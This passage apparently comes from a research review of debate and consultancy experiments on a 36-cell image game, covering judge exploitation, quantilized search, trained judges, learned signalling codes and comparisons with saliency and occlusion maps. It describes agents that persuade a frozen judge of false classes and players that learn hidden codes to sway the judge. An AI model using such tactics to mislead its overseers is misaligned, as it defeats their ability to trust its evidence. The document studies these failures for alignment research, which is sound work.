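| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
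| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

The consultancy and debate columns give selection accuracy. Debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Without the rest of the experiment, these results would look like clear support for the idea that an opponent helps reveal the truth.

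The ensemble results undermine that conclusion. On raw digits, a four-turn debate is 34.7 points more accurate than a single random mask, but averaging over random masks accounts for 32.9 of those points. On whitened digits and both versions of CIFAR-10, the ensemble is more accurate than debate. Consultancy is less accurate than the ensemble in every case, even though its lone agent searches for the best evidence and the ensemble doesn't search.

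An invented example shows why a maximum can do worse than an average. Suppose the image is a 4. The judge's probability for "4" averages 0.55 over all masks and never exceeds 0.98. Its probability for "9" averages 0.20 but reaches 0.99 on six masks. The ensemble answers 4, because those six are one in 10,000 masks and hardly affect the average. The consultant answers 9, because a single mask gives "9" a higher probability than any mask gives "4".

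An opponent makes the freak masks useless. To keep the score for "9" at 0.99, the first agent would need two cells that form a freak mask with every one of the 561 pairs the opponent could add, but there are only six freak masks. Without them, the ordinary support for the 9 is weak, so the first agent does better by defending the 4.

Even a well-trained judge has this weakness. A well-calibrated judge that is 99.9% sure of its answer on some group of random masks is still wrong on one in 1,000 of them, and the consultant can search for those. Consultancy's poor results could therefore come from quirks of the network, or from cells that would be good evidence if chance had picked them, like the bottom curve in the game between a 5 and a 6. The published results use only one frozen judge per set of images, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

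The ensemble has its own advantage in covering the whole picture, four cells at a time, and it still takes little compute. In a follow-up experiment on whitened clothing images, averaging over 256 masks gave 64.4%, compared with 64.6% for all 58,905. But the ensemble works only because random parts of these images usually favour the true class. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it.

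### The mask that gets everything right

The experimenters also calculated how well the frozen judge could do with ideal help. For each image, they found the mask that made the judge most confident in the class predicted by the full-image classifier. On these masks the judge gets 99.2% of digits right, the same as the full-image classifier. The largest gap on the other sets is 2.3 points, on whitened CIFAR-10.

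So almost every digit has four cells that lead the judge to the right answer. But the selection starts from an answer that is nearly always right and searches 58,905 masks for one that produces it. A judge with enough arbitrary reactions would pass this test on masks that contain no class information, so the result doesn't show that the four cells contain what makes the digit a 3 or an 8.

Consultancy shows that wrong answers can also have persuasive masks. On whitened digits, the judge reaches 99.7% accuracy with ideal help, yet on 28% of the same images the most persuasive mask supports a false class. On nearly all of that 28%, a helper that knew the right answer could find a mask that convinces the judge of it, but a helper arguing for a wrong answer could find a convincing mask too. The judge cannot tell from the mask which kind of helper chose it.

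### Turning the search up and down

If searching hard makes the consultant dishonest, a weaker search should make it more honest. The experimenters tested this with quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016 as a way to limit optimisation. A quantilizer ranks a set of actions that people trust to be mostly harmless, then picks one at random from the best fraction q instead of always taking the top one. In *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*, for example, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of the actions a person might take.

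The method comes with a simple guarantee:

chance of picking a given action ≤ (1/q) × its chance under the original distribution

If one mask in 10,000 is a freak and the consultant picks at random from the best 1%, it shows a freak mask at most 1% of the time. If it always picked the best mask, it could show a freak every time.

In this game, the consultant ranks the masks for each class by the judge's confidence in that class. It then commits to

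the class with the largest average of P_c(m) over its k best masks

and shows the judge one of those k masks at random. With k = 1, this is full consultancy. With k = 58,905, it is the random-mask ensemble. Everything in between is a consultant of intermediate strength. In debate, both players choose at random among their k best moves. Each player foresees exactly how all the later moves will be randomised, so these agents are weak only in the sense that they often pick a move other than the best.

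As the consultant gets stronger, its selection accuracy falls almost continuously on all six sets. It loses a total of 3.1 points on raw digits, 21.9 on whitened clothing and 22.8 on whitened digits. At intermediate strengths, its accuracy never exceeds the ensemble's by more than 0.17 points. Debate's accuracy stays roughly level and ends between 4.0 points below the ensemble's and 1.8 above it. Debate does best at some intermediate strengths, where it beats the ensemble by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on raw digits and less than one on the rest.

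If the winning pixels exploit the judge, more search should produce more wins for false claims. In consultancy, more search raises the share of whitened digits on which a false claim wins from 5.3% to 28.0%, but in debate the share rises only to about 7%.

On five of the six sets, judge accuracy rises as the consultant gets stronger, up to a point, and then falls. On whitened digits, the judge is right 58.0% of the time with random masks, 79.5% with a fairly strong consultant and 72.0% with the strongest. On whitened clothing, the figures are 55.6%, 63.2% and 50.6%, so the judge does worse with the strongest consultant's masks than with random ones. On the sixth set, raw digits, accuracy keeps rising and reaches 90.4%.

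The experimenters attribute the first part of the curve to better evidence and the second part to exploitation. The second explanation is convincing, but the first is less certain. A moderately strong consultant still chooses its class by averaging over many masks, which usually gives the true class, and then shows a mask that pushes the judge towards it. The judge would therefore be right more often even if the mask worked only by accident.

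### The opponent as a regulariser

The experimenters conclude that the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, which in machine learning is anything that keeps an optimiser from exploiting quirks of what it optimises against. The opponent keeps the first agent away from rare masks that fool the judge and adds little beyond that. In theory, debate should do more, because the exchange of moves lets a limited judge decide questions it could not decide from one side's evidence alone. If that were happening here, debate should score well above the ensemble and closer to the full-image classifier. On whitened clothing, debate reaches 73.6%, compared with 97.0% for the full-image classifier.

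Games between players of unequal strength also support this. A stronger opponent makes the first agent's choice of class slightly more accurate on all six sets in two-turn games, and on five of the six in four-turn games, because the first agent has to anticipate a better reply. But it makes the judge less accurate, because the reply itself makes the revealed pixels more confusing.

Half of the revealed cells come from the opponent, whose only aim is to lower the judge's score for the claimed class, and this matters for anyone who wants to treat the cells as an explanation. At full strength, the frozen judge is right on 89.9% of raw digits after a four-turn debate, although the first agent has named the right class on 95.3%. When consultancy and debate are each run at the strength that suits the judge best, with equally strong debaters, the judge does better with consultancy on four of the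 six sets. The experimenters suggest trying a game in which the first agent reveals three cells and the opponent reveals one.

### Training the judge on chosen evidence

A frozen judge treats chosen cells as if they were random. To see what happens when it doesn't, the experimenters trained new judges on the masks that players choose against them. At each step, the players find their best moves against the current judge, the judge gives its answer, and one update of its weights reduces

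loss = average over images of −log P(true class | cells chosen against this judge)

The next game then uses a slightly different judge. The players have no weights to learn, so they and the judge can't keep learning to counter each other, and training was stable.

Recalculating perfect play after every update would take too long, so the players consider only 1,296 combinations for each image. The consultant compares 1,296 random masks. In a two-turn debate, the first agent considers 36 pairs of cells and 36 replies to each, and in a four-turn debate the players consider six cells per turn. These combinations cover 2.2% of the possible masks in consultancy, 0.37% of the possible games in two-turn debate and 0.09% in four-turn debate.

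The trained judges receive each player's cells in a separate input channel, so the input identifies who revealed each cell. To measure how much this helps, the experimenters trained control judges with the players' cells in shuffled channels. They also trained one group of judges on the cells alone and another on the cells and the classes the players name.

The results for raw digits are as follows:

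| Game | Judge accuracy, claim hidden | Same, with channels shuffled | Selection accuracy, claim hidden | Selection accuracy, claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | | | 94.4% |
| Asymmetric rule, 2 turns | 92.3% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Asymmetric rule, 4 turns | 85.2% | 73.7% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| Symmetric rule, 2 turns | 58.4% | 57.9% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Symmetric rule, 4 turns | 58.6% | 57.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
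| Opponent names its class last, 2 turns | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Opponent names its class last, 4 turns | 81.4% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

With a trained judge, consultancy is at least as good as every form of debate, because training removed the weakness that made the opponent useful. On whitened clothing with the claim shown, consultancy gets 75.5% and the best debate 76.2%, but with 10,000 test images, a difference of less than about 1.2 points could easily be chance. Debate was also slightly ahead in a later run on CIFAR-10, 46.0% to 44.9%, but the experimenters judge that this difference is not statistically significant either.

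The four-turn debates do worse than the two-turn ones almost everywhere, including in the control runs, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. The limited search may be partly responsible. The number of turns makes almost no difference with exact play against the frozen judge, but here a player in a four-turn game can choose from only six random cells at a time. The limited search also weakens the case against debate a little, because the theory assumes perfect players and these were far from perfect.

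### Accurate answers from uninformative cells

Under the symmetric rule, the first agent names the right class in 93.8% of two-turn games, but a judge that sees only the revealed cells is right in 58.4%, about the same as with a random mask. The two agents often name the same class, which fixes the payoff at zero, so neither has a reason to reveal informative cells.

The first agent still has an incentive to name the correct class. If it named a false one, the opponent could name a better one and support it with evidence. That possibility is enough to keep the first agent's claim accurate, so the evidence never has to appear. A debate can therefore produce the right label nearly every time without revealing anything about why the label is right.

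Under the third rule, the opponent names its class only after the last cell, which restores the incentive to reveal something useful. Judge accuracy rises to 87.8% in two-turn games. Selection accuracy falls from 93.8% to 88.1% when the claim is hidden but reaches 94.1% when the judge can see the claim.

### What a judge learns when it hears the claim

When the judge sees the claimed class, its accuracy matches selection accuracy in every version of the game. The judge has learned to accept the first agent's claim. If it accepted every claim equally, the first agent could name any class, and the judge would soon be wrong most of the time. Each mistake raises the judge's loss, so it learns to give lower scores to claims that the cells contradict. The first agent then avoids those claims because they lower its score.

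The check works only as far as the judge can tell true claims from false ones. With four cells and a small network, some false claims will always score higher than the truth, and the first agent will make them. Training can't remove these errors once the judge has learned all it can.

The shuffled controls perform differently in the two groups. With the claim hidden, knowing who revealed each cell improves judge accuracy by 5.3 points in two-turn games under the asymmetric rule and by 11.5 in four-turn games. With the claim shown, the controls do about as well as the real debates. One explanation is that a judge that can't see the claim uses the channels to work out which class the first agent is defending, and then believes it. The experimenters raise this possibility themselves. (The two groups of judges also have different network designs, so the comparison between them is not exact.)

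Another version of the experiment, in which the judge only had to say whether the first agent's claim was correct, failed. Training loss fell steadily for all 13 judges, but ten of them ended with selection accuracy between 9.8% and 10.3%, which is chance, and the best reached 20.4%. Presumably, the judges learned to answer "false" every time, which is correct 90% of the time if nine claims in ten are false. Such answers don't reward the first agent for naming the true class.

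### Better evidence, or a code

When the claim is hidden, the trained judge names 95.8% of digits correctly from the consultant's four cells. The frozen judge never exceeded 93.6% with a consultant of any strength, and it scored 60.6% with a random mask. More search made the consultant less honest with the frozen judge, but it helps when the judge is trained with the consultant. On whitened clothing, the trained judge reaches 73.5% when the consultant compares 324 masks and 76.6% when it compares 1,296. An ensemble with the same network design scores 64.6%.

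This is the experiment's best evidence that chosen cells can carry more class information than random ones. On CIFAR-10, however, consultancy beats the ensemble by less than one point, so the advantage is not general.

Another possible explanation is that the judge learns a code from the helper's choices, as in the example of photographs of sea and sky. The simplest codes fail in this game because the consultant doesn't know the label and doesn't favour the truth. If every photograph contains both sea and sky, the consultant picks whichever patch the judge scores higher, so its choice is the same for boats and islands.

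More elaborate codes can survive. In Wäldchen and colleagues' ring, each of the six features appears in one image of each class. Suppose the judge reads every feature as Merlin's code requires, but its confidence decreases slightly with each feature from a to f. A consultant that only maximizes the score then shows the right feature for five of the six images. It fails on image 1, which contains f and a, because it shows a. The judge is right 83% of the time, even though no feature carries class information by itself. Training might never produce this arrangement, but high accuracy can't rule it out.

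A follow-up experiment shows that players and judges in this game do learn codes when they have the chance. The experimenters let players attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each revealed cell. The bits had no meaning at the start of training. By the end, the judge's answers depended on them, and in the debates 70% to 87% of the information in the first agent's bits concerned the class it had claimed. Accuracy hardly changed:

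| Game | Whitened clothing, no bits | Whitened clothing, with bits | CIFAR-10, no bits | CIFAR-10, with bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 72.5% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Debate, 2 turns | 71.7% | 71.9% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Debate, 4 turns | 63.8% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

The figures are judge accuracies. The bits couldn't add much, because the judge in this experiment could already see the claim. A judge that can't see the claim would have more use for a hint, which the first agent could hide only in its choice of cells. The experimenters did not test the hidden-claim judges for such hints, though they could have measured how often the same revealed cells occur in digits of other classes, as Wäldchen and colleagues did for their masks.

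### What the cells can and cannot be

A player that searches hard enough will pick cells that move a frozen judge towards a false class, and it does so on half of all whitened clothing images. So persuading a frozen judge is poor evidence that a cell lies in a class-defining region. With an opponent, persuasion is better evidence that the label is correct, but the opponent helps largely by blocking bad masks, which doesn't require the first agent to reveal distinctive strokes.

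Whitening narrows the statistical reading. In raw digits, the position of a single patch of ink may make one class more likely. Whitening removes such differences in the averages, and debate still reaches 93.3%, so its success does not depend on them. But because whitening can leave traces of the label behind, we may learn nothing about the cells that work on ordinary images from those that work on whitened ones. A person could not settle the matter by looking, either, unless the digits were still legible after whitening.

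A trained judge is less likely to be exploited, at least by a search no stronger than the one it trained against. A consultant that could check all 58,905 masks might still find errors that one limited to 1,296 misses. Accuracy figures still cannot establish whether the cells carry real class information or work partly as a code.

The frozen judge can't tell a revealed blank cell from a hidden one, so a player can in effect pass its turn by revealing an empty corner of the picture. This restores a condition that the 2018 rules excluded and that the ring counterexample to debate requires. In that counterexample, Morgana withholds the second feature. The problem mostly disappears in photographs, where few cells are completely black, and in whitened images, where most of the background inside the drawn area is no longer zero.

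### How much weight the experiment can bear

The work is a forum post, the networks are small, and the tables report one trained judge per condition. The experimenters don't rule out that larger judges could make better use of an opponent on more complicated images.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*, the later title of *my personal research agenda version 1*, is very likely an earlier report of the same project, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Its game also has 36 cells, four reveals, and debates of two and four turns. It reports about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy on digits, which match the exact figures of 95.3% and 90.4% after rounding. In places, the agenda describes the 95% as a share of the full-image classifier's accuracy, but that share would be 96%, so the figure is probably plain accuracy.

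The post shows a few example games with the chosen cells marked, but it does not analyse where the cells lie across the test set or report whether they fall on distinctive strokes or change with the rival class. The experimenters have released their code, the weights of the trained judges, and the frozen judges' probabilities for every mask of every test image. Anyone can use these to recompute the cells that perfect players choose for a given digit and compare them with a saliency or occlusion map.

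## Comparing revealed pixels with saliency and occlusion maps

No published study seems to have measured how much the pixels chosen in a debate overlap with an importance map. Irving et al. and the AI Safety Camp group report win rates, and *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports accuracies.

The closest work on debate is *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025). Two agents put forward visual features of an image, one for the class that a classifier ranks highest and the other for the runner-up. Kori et al. score these debates by how faithfully they reproduce the classifier's predictions and how often the agents end up agreeing, but don't measure whether the features lie in the regions a heatmap would highlight.

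*Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels* (2016) makes a similar comparison without a debate. It randomly perturbs the pixels that people labelled as object boundaries and records how far a classifier's score falls, then does the same with an equal number of the top pixels from a heatmap. Perturbing the heatmap's pixels lowered the score more, even though they didn't match the human labels. So anyone comparing a debate with "the important pixels" first has to decide whether that means important to the classifier or to people.

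### Three maps of one image

An importance map can describe the sparse judge (the judge's map), an accurate classifier that sees the whole image (the full-image map), or the choice between two particular classes (the contrastive map).

The judge's map is the easiest to make and the least useful here. It marks the pixels that sway the judge, which are also the pixels players try to reveal, so the map and the revealed pixels can agree even if the judge responds to irrelevant features. Suppose the judge treats any ink in the bottom left corner as a sign of an 8. A liar claiming an 8 will reveal that corner, and the judge's map for "8" will mark it, so the overlap will be high even though the liar is exploiting the judge.

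A full-image map avoids this circularity but covers only one class at a time. The difference shows up in a 5 and a 6 drawn on 36 cells:

```
       5                6
  . . . . . .      . . . . . .
  . # # # # .      . # . . . .
  . # . . . .      . # . . . .
  . # # # . .      . # # # . .
  . . . . # .      . # . . # .
  . # # # . .      . # # # . .
```

Take a simple classifier whose score for a digit is the number of cells that match its drawing. Shown the 5, it gives "5" a score of 36 and "6" a score of 32. Changing one cell then lowers the scores as follows:

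| Cells in the 5 | Number | Fall in "5" when painted black | Fall in "5" minus "6" when painted black | Fall in "5" minus "6" when ink and black are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar, right of the corner | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ink that the 6 shares | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap at the lower left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blank in both digits | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full-image map for "5" gives all 12 inked cells the same importance, although nine of them don't help to rule out a 6. The contrastive map made with black paint keeps only the top bar, and misses the gap because the gap is already black. Swapping ink and black finds all four cells that separate the two drawings.

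Occlusion also differs from debate because it hides one region to find what a classifier needs, while a debate reveals only a few cells to find what is enough. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In its example, a classifier is still more than 90% confident given only a few fragments of a seal, including parts of the face with whiskers, though even a person would find the animal hard to recognise. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence.

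The two tests can disagree when an image contains the same evidence more than once. If a classifier needs only one cell of the top bar to rule out a 6, hiding any single cell changes nothing because two others remain. An occlusion map would show no importance there, yet revealing one of those cells to the sparse judge could decide the game. A tutorial by Google's PAIR research group describes a failure of this kind. On a fine grid, the occlusion map for the tutorial's "Watermark Model" doesn't highlight the lower left of the picture, because covering one box doesn't show the effect of covering several together.

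### Contrastive and occlusion tests on digits

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tested contrastive maps by erasing parts of handwritten digits. They trained a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly, then scored each pixel of an 8 for both "8" and "3":

difference for a pixel = its importance for "8" − its importance for "3"

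"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" introduces DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a blank reference image. The paper tests the method on 1,000 images of the digit 8. The test erases up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with those whose scores for 8 most exceed their scores for 3, and measures how far the network's log-odds move from 8 towards 3. A second test uses 6 as the target instead. DeepLIFT moved the log-odds further than the gradient-based methods tested. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did badly, perhaps because discarding them makes it harder to tell classes apart.

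When the honest player defends an 8 against a 3, this test suggests that its pixels should fall on the left-hand curves, which have to be erased before the 8 looks like a 3. But the test can't use only the pixels revealed in the 2018 game. Erasing three of a digit's about 150 pixels would barely affect an accurate classifier, so one would have to erase the stroke around each revealed pixel. Erasing also works only when the target digit has less ink. It can turn an 8 into a 3 but not a 3 into an 8, so it misses the same blank regions that the nonzero-pixel rule excludes.

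The region swaps that Goyal and colleagues applied to MNIST and to birds don't have that problem. A swap copies either ink or background from the rival image, so it can close the gap in a 5 as easily as remove the top bar. The result depends on which 6 the regions come from, though, and an unusual 6 could make an ordinary part of the 5 look important. Averaging over many 6s would reduce that risk.

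*CV Lab 6*, a teaching exercise, applies ordinary occlusion to digits. Dividing a 24 by 24 pixel image into 4 by 4 patches gives 36 patches, the same as the number of cells in the later debate game. The exercise suggests, without measurements, that a good map of a 7 might mark the top bar, which distinguishes it from a 1, and that a good map of a 9 might mark the closed loop, which distinguishes it from a 4. It also treats importance spread over the blank background as a sign of poor training or overfitting, which is reasonable for the margins but not for the gap in a 5.

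In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) dealt with repeated evidence by hiding many regions at once. Their method shows a classifier thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives each pixel the average class score over the copies in which it was visible. They tested it on photographs, not digits, but it fits the 36-cell game well because the judge trained on random masks. The main difference is that their masks kept about half of the image visible, whereas the judge sees only four of the 36 cells, or 11%. A cell that hardly matters when half the digit is visible can matter a great deal when almost everything else is hidden.

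### Why a map is not ground truth

All of these maps depend on what replaces the hidden part. According to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), a fixed filler such as a single colour produces images unlike any the classifier was trained on, so the map partly reflects how the classifier responds to unfamiliar images. The paper instead fills the gap with plausible content from a generative model that has seen the rest of the image. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* adds that removing evidence can accidentally introduce new evidence. For example, a black patch across a digit's stroke creates two loose ends, which may look like part of another digit.

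The choice of filler can decide which method appears best. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) lists 28 implementations of attribution methods, which score pixels or regions, and evaluates such methods on detectors of AI-generated images. Its main test replaces parts of the image with blur. The paper acknowledges that this favours methods like its occlusion method, which also works by blurring. In a control run that used a mean value instead of blur, the advantage of methods that hide whole regions became a disadvantage.

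In the 36-cell game, this problem affects the sparse judge less than it affects an accurate classifier, because the judge was trained on images with 32 black cells. A classifier trained only on complete digits may respond erratically to masked ones. The judge's own map therefore has the fewest technical problems, but it can't rule out exploitation. A classifier trained on digits with varying numbers of hidden cells would give a better full-image map, as long as it stayed accurate on complete digits.

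Even a perfect method would describe only one classifier. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes a hypothetical set of pictures, each made of two identical copies side by side. Two classifiers that each used a different copy would be equally accurate, but their maps would share no pixels. The paper describes such a complete split as unlikely in ordinary pictures. Partial splits are more plausible on digits, where a 5 differs from a 6 at both the top bar and the gap. If the honest player reveals the bar and the classifier relies on the gap, the revealed pixels will not overlap the classifier's map, although both features are good evidence. Averaging maps from several accurate classifiers makes this misleading result less likely.

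#### Sanity checks and retraining

Some maps hardly depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by randomising a network's learned weights and by training a network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both cases. Guided backpropagation maps changed little when they randomised the weights of the upper layers, and some maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heatmap, passes both checks, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes.

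An edge detector is particularly misleading on MNIST because a digit is almost all strokes. A map that only traced the ink would look convincing and would overlap with the players' pixels, since the 2018 players were allowed to reveal only ink. Passing the sanity checks rules out this explanation, but it doesn't show that the most important region on the map is the right one.

Retraining addresses the problem of strange inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked highest from both the training and the test images, then trained a new network on what was left. Because the new network had seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar filler. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. With 90% of pixels removed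 at random, a retrained network still correctly classified more than 60% of photographs in a standard collection.

That last result limits what removal can show about a debate. Even if a new classifier does well on digits without the revealed cells, those cells may still have been excellent evidence, since the remaining strokes can also identify the digit. As with Carter and colleagues' retraining test, the positions of the removed cells could also reveal the label if the honest player knew it when choosing them.

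#### Maps that win different tests

How well a map performs depends heavily on the test. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares its own maps with those of Grad-CAM and the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on photographs of birds and pets. In an insertion test, a program reveals pixels in the map's order and records how quickly the classifier becomes confident. In a deletion test, it removes pixels in that order and records how quickly confidence falls. On birds, the new method outperforms the best of the others by about 13.4 percentage points on insertion and 24.5 on deletion. On pets, the margins are 7.1 and 18.7.

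Score-CAM nevertheless comes first on a measure of how well the map's area matches the object's outline. The paper explains that a small distinctive part can be enough for the decision without covering the whole object. These results also come from inventors testing their own method. The insertion test is closer to debate, since it rewards pixels that quickly raise a classifier's confidence. But a lone advocate facing a frozen judge also selects pixels this way, and it can succeed by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

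Laying the revealed cells over a heatmap and judging the match by eye would also be unwise. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), participants saw saliency maps for networks trained on photographs with captions in the picture. The networks relied much more on the photograph than the caption. Each participant completed six tasks, covering three kinds of object and two kinds of map. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference in importance between photograph and caption or picked the wrong one. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not.

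### Measuring the overlap on 36 cells

The overlap is easy to calculate for the 36-cell game, because the experimenters released the frozen judge's probabilities for all 58,905 masks of each test image. As before, D(m) is the judge's logit for the true digit minus its logit for the lie. The files hold probabilities, but log P_true − log P_lie gives the same difference, since the softmax divides both by the same total. Each cell is visible in 6,545 masks and hidden in the other 52,360, so the judge's contrastive map is

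effect of a cell = average of D(m) over the 6,545 masks that show it − average of D(m) over the 52,360 masks that hide it

The next step is to count how many of the four cells with the largest effects the players revealed. RISE's simpler average, taken over only the masks that show a cell, ranks the cells in the same order.

Two random sets of four cells share 4 × 4 / 36 = 0.44 cells on average. They have no cell in common 61% of the time, one 34% of the time, and two or more 5% of the time. Over 10,000 images, chance would shift the average by only about 0.01, so even a trivial excess over 0.44 would be statistically significant, and the size of the excess matters more than its significance.

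For digits, 0.44 is also too low a baseline. The 5 drawn above has 12 inked cells. If the map's four cells and the players' four cells were each chosen at random from those 12, they would share 4 × 4 / 12 = 1.33 cells on average, three times as many as 0.44. A fair baseline would use random cells with about as much ink as the ones the players chose.

Here is an invented game on that 5, with the liar claiming a 6. M marks the top four cells of an accurate contrastive map, H the honest player's cells and L the liar's:

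```
    Map's top four     Revealed cells
     . . . . . .        . . . . . .
     . . M M M .        . . . H H .
     . . . . . .        . . . . . .
     . . . . . .        . . . . . .
     . M . . . .        . . . . L .
     . . . . . .        . . L . . .
```

The honest player scores two out of two. Two random cells from the whole grid would score 0.22 on average, and two random inked cells would score 0.5. Random inked cells would get a perfect score in 4.5% of games, so one game like this is weak evidence. The liar scores zero, which would be expected if it can identify the cells that would expose its lie.

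A combined score of two out of four would hide this pattern, because the score would be the same if each player had revealed one of the map's top four cells. A liar that reveals one of those cells is helping its opponent. Scoring the players separately also provides a second test, because a liar that knows what separates the digits should reveal top-four cells less often than if it chose inked cells at random.

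#### Who counts as honest

The published games against the frozen judge don't assign honest and lying roles, but one can sort the moves by whether the first agent's class is true. In four-turn debates on MNIST, the first agent chooses a false class on 470 of 10,000 images (4.7%). On those images, its two cells support the false class, and the opponent's cells attack that class without having to support the true one.

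Those 470 images are the ones on which this judge is easiest to mislead, so comparing their cells with the honest cells on the other 9,530 would mix up the effects of lying and difficult handwriting. A cleaner test would assign the roles, as Irving and colleagues did, and play all nine lies on every image. The honest and lying players would then appear on the same digits, in 90,000 games, with D(m) as the payoff. The stored probabilities are enough to calculate perfect play in each game.

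The same moves can then be compared with a contrastive map from accurate full-image classifiers. Hiding one cell at a time takes 36 evaluations per image, or 360,000 for the test set. Using several classifiers and fillers would multiply that number, but the total would still be manageable. At least one version should replace each cell with the matching cell from images of the rival digit, so that blank cells can count as evidence.

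Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first compares the honest player's cells from the game against a 6 with the same image's map against a 3. If they match that map as well as the map against a 6, the player is revealing generally useful ink rather than rebutting the specific false claim. The second applies the sanity checks to debate by repeating the game with a judge that has random weights and measuring the overlap again. Since that judge has learned nothing about digits, any remaining overlap comes from the ink, the grid or the rules.

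### What high and low overlap would mean

High overlap between the revealed pixels and the accurate classifiers' contrastive maps would be good evidence against judge exploitation if it were well above the ink baseline and changed with the lie. Errors peculiar to a small sparse judge would be unlikely to lead the players to the same cells that several accurate classifiers need. The overlap would not rule out statistical clues that mean nothing to people, so the test with redrawn digits and human viewers is still needed.

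If the honest player's cells match the judge's map but not the other maps, the player is more likely to be exploiting the judge. But the sparse judge might instead have learned a real clue that matters only when most of the digit is hidden, so this result would need to be checked with other sparse judges.

Low overlap is harder to interpret because the map scores cells one at a time, while the players choose sets of cells. Once one cell of the top bar is visible, a second adds little, so a good honest player may reveal a cell elsewhere next. That player would score one out of two on the map above, despite playing better than one that revealed both top-bar cells.

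The averaged map can also miss exploitation completely. In the earlier example, six unusual masks allowed a 4 to be passed off as a 9. Even if all six shared a cell, they would raise that cell's average probability for "9" by less than 0.001, because 6,545 masks contain it. A lone advocate could therefore win every time with a cell that looks unimportant on the judge's map. If a player's choices agree poorly with that map, the player may have found a rare combination to exploit, or it may have sensibly chosen complementary evidence.

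One way around this is to score whole sets, as *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels* did. The test would replace the revealed cells in the complete image with the matching cells from a rival digit and measure how far an accurate classifier's preference for the true digit falls. It would then do the same with the map's top four cells and with four random inked cells. If the revealed cells cause nearly as large a fall as the map's top four, they matter to the accurate classifier even if the two sets share no cells. For the honest player alone, the comparison should use two cells in each set.

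It may be most useful to compare debate with a lone advocate for the true digit, using the same judge and images. The advocate should reveal two cells, as the honest player does in a debate, and two random cells can complete its mask. If the honest player's cells match the accurate contrastive map more closely than the advocate's do, the opponent has improved the evidence as well as the verdict. If they don't, that would support the view that the opponent is mainly a regulariser.

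## Debates designed to explain a classifier

Suppose every 5 in a classifier's training images has a small white dot in the corner, and the classifier learns to recognise a 5 by the dot. A good explanation of its answers should point to the dot. But the dot would be poor evidence in a debate about the true class, because it isn't what makes the digit a 5.

Irving and colleagues designed their game to find the true class. Two later methods from Imperial College London use debate to explain an existing classifier. The first player defends the class the classifier predicted, even if it is wrong, and the debate succeeds if it reproduces that prediction. If the classifier classifies a 5 as a 6, the players should show what led to the prediction of 6.

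### Visual Debates

In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) first split a trained network into a part that turns the image into internal features and a part that turns those features into a class. The features vary continuously, which makes them awkward to argue about, so the method learns a fixed list of typical features, called a codebook, and replaces each of the network's features with the nearest entry. A second classifier, the surrogate, then learns to predict the original network's answer from the codebook entries.

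The players take turns naming entries. In an illustration, the network has classified a picture as a cat. One player points to the ears, and the other responds by pointing to the fur, which a dog also has. The first player then points to the eyes, and the second to the forehead and nose. Unlike the players in the 2018 game, these players never see the whole image at once. They learn about it from the features already named and from the surrogate's response to them.

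After each pair of features, the first player gains reward if the pair accounts for most of the surrogate's decision. Otherwise, the second player does. At the end, the surrogate classifies the image from the debated features alone. If its answer matches only one player's final claim, that player gains further reward and the other loses reward. Before they compete, both players train by supporting the network's prediction.

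Kori, Glocker and Toni hypothesize that both players will argue honestly about the image once neither can gain by changing strategy alone. They also hypothesize that some features are unique to one class and others are shared by several, and that the player supporting the prediction will use the unique features while its opponent uses the shared ones. If the pixel game followed a similar division, the honest player would reveal the top bar of a 5, and a liar claiming a 6 would reveal the bottom curve.

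They tested the method on simple geometric shapes (a collection called SHAPE), on MNIST and on AFHQ, a collection of animal photographs. The accuracy of the debates depends heavily on their length:

| Images | Features in codebook | 4 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 64 | 58% | 80% | 93% | 94% |
| MNIST | 64 | 52% | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| MNIST | 128 | 52% | 64% | 73% | 74% |
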